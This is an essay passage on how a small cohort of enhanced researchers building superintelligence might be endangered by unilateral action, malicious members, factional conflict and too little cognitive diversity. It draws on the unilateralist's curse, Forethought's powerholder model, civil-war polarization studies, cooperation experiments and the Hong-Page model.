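The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the mathematics assumes naive people, who act on their own impressions without considering what everyone else's silence implies. Suppose any of fifteen people can publish a particular paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If one of them thinks the paper is good, their choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If those fourteen are following their own impressions, they must all think the paper is bad. A rational person would therefore stay silent too.

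But if everyone reasons this way, nobody can infer anything from the others' silence, and each person should trust their own impression after all. In the post's stable solution, each person with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. A bad paper then gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all fifteen are naive, but a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. If the group took a majority vote instead, it would publish a bad paper only 1.7% of the time. Greater rationality would help a cohort considerably, though much less than voting does in this example.

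Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted handwashing. It adds that people already face strong pressures to conform, including loyalty to friends and outright punishment, so adding a principle of conformity would slow progress in most fields.

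Bostrom and colleagues raise much the same objection, using Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. They also accept that the curse may have done good on balance in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. On this view, the right amount of independence depends on whether a group already defers too much or too little. A tight-knit cohort like those TsviBT worries about might need more dissent in its discussions but still need to restrain its members from acting alone.

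A reader replying to the second post noted that the argument assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good, so it fits a cohort with shared values better than one whose members want different things. If the members disagree about what is good, a vote both averages out their mistakes about a single true value and decides whose values prevail.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society often manages the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing are designed to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs are often wrong about their own projects, yet a market economy benefits from letting them try. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three.

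A cohort working on superintelligence could not rely on such later safeguards. Armstrong also describes how researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work by pointing to internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those methods had developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to think they suited research with a small risk of catastrophe. A uniform cohort whose members reviewed one another's plans would be prone to the same weakness.

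### The malicious few

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are more worried about people who intend harm. In 2008 they argued that scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for ever smaller groups to kill millions. Even if very few people would want to do this, a large population is bound to include some. They concluded that scientists should urgently look for moral enhancement, or biological ways to make people more altruistic and just. They thought it should be compulsory if it proved safe and effective.

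Their argument depends heavily on how many people are enhanced. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a random group of a million people would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person, while a random group of twenty would have a 0.002% chance. The argument is therefore much stronger against enhancing everyone than against enhancing a small cohort, unless enhancement itself makes malice more common or the programme attracts malicious people.

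It also relies on the claim that causing great harm is easier than doing equally great good. Harris (2010) disputes this in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Persson and Savulescu had noted that a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save that many lives as quickly. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. He also cites the eradication of smallpox, which saved lives on a scale comparable to the disease's death toll.

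Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that such opportunities are rare. Any driver could plough into a crowd today, but few people will ever be in a position to save one. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place to stay up but falls when one is removed. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, while releasing the virus at major airports would spread it much faster.

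Their argument is stronger, at least for harms that a single person can start. If so, harmful and beneficial actions may fall under different decision rules even within the same cohort. One member might be enough to leak the design of a dangerous AI, while building a safe one might require years of cooperation from most of the others. In that case, enlarging the cohort adds more opportunities for disaster than for success.

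Harris also thinks Persson and Savulescu pay too much attention to wickedness. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that in a global village "there will be global village idiots" and that one could be too many. Moral enhancement would not stop a well-meaning person from making a catastrophic mistake. If cognitive enhancement were delayed until moral enhancement was ready, people would die whom faster science could have saved. Harris considers cognitive enhancement the best available defence against disasters, including engineered diseases.

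Persson and Savulescu deny proposing such a delay. They had said only that faster science was worse in one respect, and they see no reason researchers cannot pursue both kinds of enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that opposing cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two can be separated, because making someone think better may partly involve making them morally better.

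Moral enhancement would also have to reach everyone to remove the threat from a tiny minority. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, say this is probably unachievable, because even vaccination programmes almost never reach every person. A programme enhancing twenty people could treat all of them, but if they all received the same moral treatment, any flaw in it would be a new common cause of failure. For instance, a drug that made everyone more trusting might leave the cohort unable to recognise the one member for whom it had failed.

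Harris has a different objection to treatments that would make wrongdoing impossible. He argues that people can be virtuous only if they are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now, and would be no less free. A programme concerned only with safety could perhaps ignore this dispute, but its members might still care about it.

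### A model with rare good people as well

The arguments so far treat an additional person mainly as an additional danger. *The value of moral diversity*, which Forethought posted on the EA Forum on 14 April 2026, also considers the chance that an additional person will be unusually good. Forethought is a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. The essay examines how many people should share power after such a transition if the aim is a nearly ideal future. It credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with the basic model.

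The model divides the people who hold power into several types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings, which the essay treats as the correct goal. "Rivals" care just as much about vast resources but want to use them in an incompatible way, perhaps by leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the most common type, want a pleasant life in this galaxy and care little about distant ones.

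Suppose the powerholders buy regions of space at auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, leaving distant ones cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally wealthy, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its potential value. If there were no rivals, a single bodhisattva could be enough to achieve all of it.

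Forethought roughly estimates how common bodhisattvas are. It guesses that 0.1–50% of people are sufficiently committed to doing the most good they can, that 10–50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1–100% of those have the right moral intuitions to start from. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. Rivals may be about as common, because they share many traits with bodhisattvas.

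When there are few powerholders, each additional one raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once there are enough powerholders to include some bodhisattvas or rivals, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but does not improve it on average. Forethought estimates that adding people keeps helping up to about 100,000 or a million.

The model also includes "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to seize distant galaxies, or threaten to destroy the universe to extort concessions. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one person could do this. It puts the proportion of destroyers between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, which it calls a wild guess. With destroyers included, adding people helps only until the group reaches about 10,000.

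A short formula approximates the model. Let p, q and d be the proportions of bodhisattvas, rivals and destroyers, all small, and let N be the number of powerholders. The chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival is about 1 − e^(−(p+q)N). If it does, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q), because each such person is a bodhisattva with that probability. The chance that the group contains no destroyer is about e^(−dN). Multiplying the three gives the expected fraction of the best possible future:

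p/(p + q) · (1 − e^(−(p+q)N)) · e^(−dN).

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best number of people, ln(1 + (p + q)/d)/(p + q). If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and one in a million is a destroyer, the best number is about 26,500.

| Number of powerholders | Expected fraction of the best possible future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
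| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 26,500 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% |

The peak is broad, so a number three or four times too high or too low does only slightly worse than the best one. The best number also depends only weakly on how common destroyers are. It is about 5,500 if they are one in 10,000, and about 50,000 if they are one in 100 million. The proportions of bodhisattvas and rivals matter more, and the top of Forethought's range for bodhisattvas alone is 250,000 times the bottom.

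### Shared goals and better reflection

Forethought gives other reasons for having more powerholders, which apply even if most people are rivals. One is moral public goods, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines as things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a unit spent on such a good at a fraction m of a unit spent on private aims. If all N people contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains mN, so everyone benefits once N exceeds 1/m. Forethought guesses that m lies anywhere between one in a million and 1, which implies that the benefits of adding people continue up to about a million. The powerholders would need a government or some other way to make agreements on that scale.

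Powerholders might also think more carefully about their values if they had to argue with equals. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a serious objection. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to one another.

Someone with unusual values might also notice a moral consideration that everyone else has missed, and develop the best case for it. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, but this benefit probably stops growing at about 10,000 people, because a group that size would probably include someone willing to have AI systems search every known set of values, and even invent new ones, for insights.

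Combining these arguments, Forethought estimates that the best number of people is roughly 10,000 to a million, if they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living humans do. It warns that this result is very sensitive to guesses about hard-to-estimate quantities. Forethought's own best guess is above this range, partly because its model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. The model also assumes that value keeps rising in proportion to resources, and its results depend on what technology and institutions allow one person to do.

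The assumption about differences is especially doubtful for small groups, as Forethought acknowledges. A few people who seize power together are likely to be close allies from a similar background. The same is probably true of a cohort recruited from one research community.

### Applying the model to a cohort of twenty

With the proportions used in the table, a group of twenty randomly chosen people would have a 0.2% chance of including a bodhisattva, the same chance of including a rival, and a 0.002% chance of including a destroyer. They would almost certainly all be easygoers. Under the model, it would be better to add thousands more people, but a programme of difficult and expensive enhancement could not do that. Twenty people could agree to support a moral public good only if each valued it at least one-twentieth as much as their private aims. But they could get much of the benefit of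 arguing with equals if they really disagreed.

A programme could select people who had given up money or careers to help others, which should make bodhisattvas much more common among its members than in the general population. But rivals are also strongly committed to their goals, and an interviewer might find it hard to tell the two apart. Selecting for commitment could raise the proportions of both groups equally, leaving the bodhisattvas' expected share at one half however strict the selection was. To do better, the selectors would need to find out what candidates would want after years of reflection and with abilities nobody has yet had.

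Selection and enhancement might also make destroyers more common. Ambitious people may be more willing to take extreme steps, and enhancement could corrupt someone who was harmless when chosen. If all three proportions rose a thousandfold, to 10%, 10% and 0.1%, the best group size would fall by about the same factor, to roughly 25. Twenty people would then achieve an expected 48% of the best possible future, compared with 0.2% for twenty people chosen at random.

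If each member instead had a 5% chance of diverging and becoming a destroyer, the best size would be about seven, with an expected value of 28%. A cohort of twenty would have an expected value of only 18%. The best cohort size therefore depends on how often enhancement makes people dangerous, which nobody knows, and on whether one dangerous person is enough to cause disaster.

A majority rule would remove most of the danger from destroyers, but it could also make a lone bodhisattva powerless. In Forethought's model, one bodhisattva matters because they can spend their own share of resources without anyone's permission. If a cohort put every decision to a vote, the nineteen easygoers could outvote them. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggested a way to reduce this conflict: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Members could pursue and argue for unpopular ideas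 on their own, but would need others' agreement before doing anything irreversible. In AI research, however, an idea can itself be dangerous once someone has written it down.

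## When different values produce factions and conflict

A cohort can fall into conflict even if enhancement corrupts nobody. Suppose nine enhanced researchers have worked out how to build a safe superintelligence and must decide what aims to give it. Five want it to carry out the wishes of people now alive, while four want it to protect every creature that can suffer, including the farm animals most of those people want to eat. All nine held these views before joining the programme. Unlike a rogue member acting alone, each side has allies and believes it is doing right.

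### From disagreement to conflict

Different values lead to conflict only when several conditions hold. The members' aims must require different actions, and people who share an aim must organise around it. The sides must also want something they cannot both have, and lack a mutually trusted way to settle the dispute.

Any of these conditions may fail. People with very different aims often want the same thing in practice. A Muslim jurist and an atheist who campaigns for animal rights would both prefer that AI did not kill everyone, so they could work together on the technical problem for years. Their disagreement might matter only once the work succeeded.

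People who agree may also never form a faction. They may not know who shares their view, or their closest friends may be on the other side. In the cohort of nine, two of the four animal advocates might trust a member of the majority more than they trust each other.

Many disagreements don't have to lead to conflict. Members who disagree about which line of research is most promising can each pursue their own, if the programme has enough money and computing power. But if there is only going to be one superintelligence, members who disagree about its aims can't each pursue their own.

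Voters in democracies regularly accept losing, partly because they expect another chance. The losing side in a five–four vote on the aims of a superintelligence would have much less reason to accept the result, because that vote might be the last one that mattered. A cohort's members would probably do better to agree on a procedure early, before anyone knows who will be in the majority.

### Why rivals might fail to reach a deal

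Fighting is wasteful, so very intelligent rivals ought to prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states fight anyway. Suppose two factions are equally likely to win a struggle, and each would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. Each can then expect 50% of the prize minus the 10% loss, or 40%. Any division that gives both sides between 40% and 60% is therefore better for both than fighting.

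Fearon argues that rational rivals may still fail to reach such a deal if they misrepresent their strength, cannot commit to keeping their promises, or cannot divide the prize. The commitment problem may be the most serious for an enhancement programme. If one faction is due to receive the next treatment first, it will soon be stronger and could break any agreement it makes now. The other faction then has a reason to act before the treatment, even though both would prefer a deal that held. Enhancing everyone at the same pace would reduce this danger.

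Forethought imagines an auction of galaxies, in which rivals divide a prize that might have seemed indivisible. Dividing it satisfies some aims better than others. Someone who wants to fill space with flourishing beings may be satisfied with a share of the galaxies, but someone who wants to abolish animal suffering will object to that suffering in any galaxy.

### Whether enhancement itself would divide people

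Gyngell and Easteal expect enhancement to create new disagreements. If people can choose which abilities to improve, some might choose concentration and others creativity, and the two may partly trade off. A later section considers whether enhancement would widen such differences. If it did, people who think in very different ways might struggle to communicate and coordinate their work, and they might also develop different values and preferences.

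Gyngell and Easteal blame this partly on what the philosopher J. D. Trout calls the "empathy gap". Most people empathise more easily with their family and community than with people of another culture or religion. A population or a cohort could therefore become worse at solving problems even though enhancement had made every person in it more able.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that people who think differently will want different things, since a mathematician and a novelist can have very different minds and still vote for the same party. Gyngell and Easteal say only that enhanced people might acquire new values in the process, and do not explain how. It could happen if enhanced people spent most of their time with the few others who could follow their reasoning.

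They propose moral enhancement as a remedy, in this case treatments that make it easier to empathise with people unlike oneself. As an example, they cite a study for the claim that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin increases empathy and helps people infer what others are thinking.

Claims of this kind have not held up well. *Does Oxytocin Affect Mind-Reading?* (Radke and de Bruijn, 2015) repeated a well-known experiment in which volunteers judge emotions from photographs of eyes, and found no overall benefit from oxytocin. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) gave 677 volunteers either oxytocin or a placebo and found no overall effect on trust.

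Some evidence also suggests that oxytocin could widen the empathy gap. De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2011) reported in *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* that Dutch men who had taken it favoured their own group more strongly over outsiders. These experiments were also small, so the finding may be no more reliable than the encouraging ones.

Even a better drug might not end the conflict, because empathy can clear up misunderstandings, and the five and the four in the example may already understand each other perfectly. A member who understands exactly why a colleague wants to protect animals can still think it wrong to impose that on eight billion people. Moral enhancement would have to make members more willing to compromise, and some of them would regard that as a corruption of their values.

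### Two large groups or ten small ones

A cohort whose members all want different things may be less prone to conflict than one that divides into two camps. Economists who study ethnic conflict have measures for this distinction. Let π be each group's share of the population. Fractionalization is

1 − Σπ²,

which is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups. It rises as a population divides into more and smaller groups. The Reynal-Querol index of polarization is

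4Σπ²(1 − π).

It gives extra weight to large groups and reaches its maximum of 1 when two groups each contain half the population.

Two equal groups have a fractionalization of 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 and a polarization of 4 × (0.125 + 0.125) = 1. With ten equal groups, fractionalization rises to 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, but polarization falls to 4 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.36. The same formulas apply to a cohort of nine.

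| How people divide | Fractionalization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ten equal groups | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Nine people: five against four | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Nine people: three groups of three | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Nine people: eight against one | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Nine people: everyone different | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Nine people with nine different aims are no more polarized than eight who agree and one who does not, because in both cases no dissenter has an ally. Three groups of three are only a little less polarized than five against four, so adding a third point of view to a cohort with two camps would not reduce polarization much.

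### What civil wars suggest

Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005), compared the two measures using data on 138 countries from 1960 to 1999. They estimated the probability that a country was in a civil war during each five-year period, controlling for income, population, terrain, exports and democracy. Ethnic fractionalization had no statistically significant effect on its own, but polarization did. An increase of one standard deviation in polarization raised the probability of civil war by 67%.

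Guatemala's population, for example, was 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups, which gives a polarization of 0.96 but a fractionalization of only 0.52. Nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

One likely reason is that a rebellion has to be organised. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol quote Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who argued that coordination is easiest when one large group identifies with the government and another of similar size with the rebels. With ten groups, the rebels would first have to build an alliance.

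The finding depends on how wars are counted. Schneider and Wiesehomeier, in a comment also titled *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, point out that a war lasting fifteen years counts three times in five-year data. When they counted only the start of each war, the effect of polarization shrank and was no longer statistically significant. It reappeared, at about half its original size, when they used a larger set of countries and included conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year. Polarization may therefore prolong wars more than it causes them.

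Measures of polarization also depend heavily on how people are grouped. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol treated Catholics and Protestants as one group, which gave the United Kingdom a religious polarization of 0.14 despite the violence in Northern Ireland. Schneider and Wiesehomeier separated them and got 0.55. A programme would have the same difficulty deciding which of its members' differences were important enough to divide them.

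In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) used data on 138 countries up to 2008 and found that polarization and fractionalization both matter. A move from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalization raised it from 12% to 25%. Which measure matters more should depend on what people are fighting over.

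In their theory, a public prize is one whose value to each winner does not depend on how many winners there are, such as political power or the dominance of a religion. The winners have to divide a private prize, such as oil revenue. Let λ be the public share of the prize, F the fractionalization and P the sum Σπ²(1 − π), which is a quarter of the Reynal-Querol index. If all groups are equally far apart in their preferences and people care as much about other members of their group as about themselves, the intensity of conflict is approximately

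λP + (1 − λ)F.

Intensity here means the value of what people spend on fighting, divided by the value of the prize. For an entirely public prize, it is 0.25 with two equal groups and 0.09 with ten. For an entirely private prize, it is 0.5 with two groups and 0.9 with ten, because smaller groups divide their winnings among fewer people. Conflict is more intense with two groups than with ten only if more than about 71% of the prize is public.

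The aims of a superintelligence would be mostly a public prize, meaning that everyone would live with the outcome, so the main danger would be a split into two large camps. Credit, salaries and computing time are private prizes, which go to individuals. A cohort of nine individualists might quarrel over these constantly, but such quarrels are probably less dangerous, and a programme can reduce them by being generous and fair.

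These studies are about countries, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of conflict in a cohort. Countries have armies, poverty and histories of violence that people still remember, and people usually inherit their ethnic group. Esteban and colleagues also assume that a society is already in some turmoil, and explain how hard its groups then fight. Still, two camps of similar size would each have allies and a realistic hope of winning, whether in a country of millions or a cohort of nine.

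### Madison's case for many factions

James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed United States constitution, that a government could remove the causes of faction only by destroying liberty or by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the good of the community. He thought that destroying liberty would be worse than faction itself, and that making all citizens alike in these ways was impracticable. People who want to run many copies of one emulated researcher hope to achieve something close to that uniformity, although separate lineages of copies might still become rivals.

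Since the causes of faction would remain, Madison looked for a way to control its effects. The majority could outvote a minority faction, so the main danger was a majority that oppressed everyone else. In a large republic with many parties and interests, a majority would be less likely to share a motive for oppression. If it did, its members would find it harder to recognize their strength and act together.

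A cohort would have only part of this protection. If nine members all had different aims, one who wanted to seize control would have to win over at least four others to get a majority. But Madison also relied on distance and numbers to keep conspirators apart, and nine colleagues who see each other every day can form an alliance quickly. He warned that smaller societies tend to have fewer parties, so one party more often holds a majority.

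The argument also applies only when a faction needs votes, so it does not cover two or three enhanced people who could release a dangerous AI by themselves.

### Conflict in ordinary teams

Studies of workplace teams are closer in scale to a cohort. In the workgroups that Jehn and colleagues studied, members of teams with differing values were less satisfied, less committed and less inclined to stay. Personal conflict accounted for these effects. Differences in education and role led to useful debate that improved performance, but the size of the improvement depended partly on how much the members' values differed.

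According to Neale, the study measured value diversity by how different members thought their goals and values were. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because people who have quarrelled for a year may conclude that their colleagues want different things, even if they began with the same aims. The study also compared existing teams rather than assigning people to teams at random.

Arguing about the task does not reliably help either. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) pooled 116 studies in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* and found that personal conflict was associated with worse results, while conflict about the task had almost no relationship with performance on average.

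Teams may be especially likely to split when several differences line up. Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the term faultline for this in 1998. Suppose a cohort has four geneticists and four mathematicians, and four of the eight are religious. If all the geneticists are religious and none of the mathematicians are, arguments about method and arguments about ethics are likely to divide the cohort the same way. If two members of each profession are religious, the cohort has the same mix of professions and beliefs, but everyone has something in common with someone on the other side.

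*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) combined 39 studies covering 4,366 teams. Teams with stronger faultlines had more task and relationship conflict, were less cohesive and performed worse. These associations were stronger in laboratories than in real workplaces, where people have more time to get to know one another. Most of this research concerns differences such as sex, race and age, so it offers only indirect evidence about deep disagreements over values.

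A programme that wants both geneticists and mathematicians, and both religious and secular members, could take a simple precaution against factions by choosing religious and secular people from each field. Stanford GSB adds that once a team has accepted a common goal, its other problems become easier to deal with, because members know that their colleagues share their intentions. Members of a cohort could have different ultimate values and still share the goal of preventing a catastrophe, at least until they achieved it.

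A split in an enhanced cohort would do much more harm than one in a relocation company, which can replace a removal worker who resigns. An enhanced researcher who resigned could take the programme's results to a rival or start a competing project. The finding about members' inclination to stay may therefore matter more for a cohort than the findings about performance.

### Whether intelligence makes people more cooperative

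Enhanced people might be better at avoiding such splits. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had students at the University of Warwick take a reasoning test and return on another day to play games for money with others who had similar scores. The experimenters did not tell the students how the groups were chosen.

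The main game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but by the end the students with higher scores were cooperating 80–90% of the time and those with lower scores about 40%.

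The difference came largely from small lapses. Students in the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, immediately gaining two points but damaging a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good.

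Intelligence helped much less under other conditions. When the chance of another round was 50% instead of 75%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. In games where breaking an arrangement brought no immediate gain, both groups kept to it equally well. The more intelligent students therefore seem to have been better at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later, without being any kinder.

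This is encouraging for the daily work of a cohort, whose members would deal with one another for years. But the decision about a superintelligence's aims might be close to the last round of the game. If one side expects the AI to give it permanent control, that side has little reason to fear retaliation.

Greater intelligence could also make factions more dangerous. In the theory of Esteban and colleagues, conflict over most kinds of prize intensifies as groups become more cohesive, because their members contribute more to the common struggle. People who are good at sustaining cooperation at work would presumably also be good at sustaining it within a faction.

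*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports an experiment in which 214 people in Heidelberg played the same game, some in groups of similar ability and some in mixed groups. Mixing raised the overall rate of cooperation. Lower-scoring players earned more in mixed groups than in groups of similar ability, while higher-scoring players earned less. The higher-scoring players also became less forgiving, apparently because their partners made more mistakes.

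None of these players knew their partner's score. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when players do know. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who could see that their partner had scored lower were about 12 percentage points less likely to begin by cooperating. The effect was stronger when the gap in scores was larger.

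Lambrecht and colleagues also tested a game in which two players earn nothing unless they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. This resembles a dispute over values more closely than the Prisoner's Dilemma does. When a player's preferred outcome was worth 48 points and the other 25, more intelligent players who knew of their advantage insisted on their preference more often but didn't get it more often, possibly because the pairs coordinated less. When the less favoured outcome was worth only 12 points, revealing the players' intelligence scores no longer significantly reduced coordination. The researchers suggest that less intelligent players were less willing to give way when they had more to lose, which discouraged their partners from insisting.

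All of these experiments involved small sums of money and people within the normal range of ability. The players had no prior loyalties, and they all valued points. The results provide little evidence about whether people can compromise over things they consider sacred.

### The enhanced and everyone else

In a real programme, people would know who had been enhanced, and the gap between the enhanced and everyone else could be far larger than any between students. The most serious division might therefore be between the cohort and the rest of humanity. The polarization index would not reflect this division, because it weights groups by the number of people in them. With twenty enhanced people in a world of eight billion, the index would be close to zero. If those twenty held half the world's effective power, weighting the groups by power instead would give a polarization of 1.

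*HIA and X-risk part 2* describes how this division could turn into conflict. People without enhancement might stop believing they had any say in the future. Governments might race to build advanced AI because a rival country was enhancing people and not sharing the method. Disputes over enhancement could also distract the public and split the countries that would need to cooperate on restraining AI. One of TsviBT's reasons for assuming open access is that restricting enhancement would "justifiably cause a lot of conflict". Enhancing only a small, selected cohort would be such a restriction, at least at first.

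In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan responded to *The Age of Em*, in which Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by vast numbers of emulated people. Caplan thinks that if these emulations had human psychology, they would probably do terrible things to the first generation of biological humans to meet them. They would live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up to a very high risk within one human generation.

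If emulations ran a thousand times faster than biological people, a thousand of their generations would pass during one of ours. If each of those generations had a 0.1% chance of starting a war with humans, the chance of at least one war would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Caplan expects the risk per generation to rise, because emulations would soon develop a separate identity and their own social networks. They would also greatly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy.

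The result depends on the risk continuing from one generation to the next. If the risk halved each generation, as the two sides built courts and treaties they trusted, the total would stay below 0.2% however many generations passed. Caplan also does not think emulation would turn out this way. In the same post, he expects people to choose unusually robot-like humans to emulate, which would leave biological humans in charge.

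The argument applies only partly to biologically enhanced people. They would live at the same speed as everyone else, and unenhanced people would vastly outnumber a first cohort and control the police, the armies and the programme's funding. Enhanced adults would also have unenhanced parents, partners and old friends, whose interests they would have reason to protect. People enhanced as embryos might grow up with fewer such ties if the programme educated them together.

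## Whether a mixed group solves research problems better than the ablest few

A cohort could keep its values, avoid splitting into factions and still fail because its research wasn't good enough. Gyngell and Easteal argue that choosing the ablest candidates regardless of how alike they are can be a mistake, because differences in how people think can matter more than individual ability when a group works on a complex problem. People who think alike tend to settle on the same mediocre solution, and none of them can see what is wrong with it.

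Supporters of mixed groups often cite two mathematical results, one about averaging guesses and the other about searching for solutions. Both assume that everyone in the group wants the same outcome, so they concern differences in how people think rather than in what they value.

### Averaging guesses

Suppose two researchers estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and the group reports the average of their guesses. If they guess 90 and 120, the average is 105 and its squared error is 25. Two copies of the first researcher would both guess 90, for a squared error of 100. Replacing one copy with the second researcher cuts the squared error by three-quarters, even though 120 is a worse guess than 90.

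A simple identity explains the gain. Let s₁ to sₙ be the guesses, c their average and θ the true value. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n)Σ(sᵢ − c)².

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If sᵢ is a member's guess, c the average guess and θ the true value, this follows from writing each error sᵢ − θ as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), then squaring and averaging. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby used the identity in 1995 to analyse groups of neural networks that make predictions together. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

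| Guesses | Average squared error | Variance of the guesses | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| 90 and 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 90 and 60 | 850 | 225 | 625 |

Two researchers each estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Guesses of 90 and 60 are as diverse as guesses of 90 and 120, but the squared error of their average is 25 times as large. If the first researcher guesses 90, averaging in a second guess reduces the error only if that guess lies between 90 and 130.

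Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, warns against reading the identity as proof that more diversity means less error. The average squared error and the variance both depend on the guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. In one of Romaniega's examples, the variance more than triples and the squared error of the average guess grows more than fortyfold. Page said in a lecture that crowds go mad when like-minded people are all wrong, but a crowd whose members disagree widely can also be badly wrong. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in a later book, which says that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

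A programme would not know its researchers' guesses in advance, but it might have some idea of how accurate they are. Suppose both members' errors average zero, the less able member's errors are typically k times as large as the abler member's, and the errors have correlation r. A simple average then beats the abler member working alone if

k < √(3 + r²) − r.

A second member whose errors are independent of the first's is worth adding even if those errors are up to 73% larger. The limit falls to 30% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 5% when it is 0.9. A somewhat weaker researcher is therefore rarely worth adding unless they make different mistakes.

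### Searching for a solution

Most research is more like a search than an estimate. Joining half of one proof to half of another doesn't make a proof, so a group has to find a good answer and recognise it. Hong and Page (2004) built a simple model of such a search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver, or agent, is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four points ahead, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. An agent's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

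Hong and Page compared teams of the ablest agents with teams drawn at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials. In each team, the first agent searches until it gets stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find an improvement.

| Team | Score of the ablest agents | Score of random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps of up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
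| 20 agents, steps of up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 agents, steps of up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

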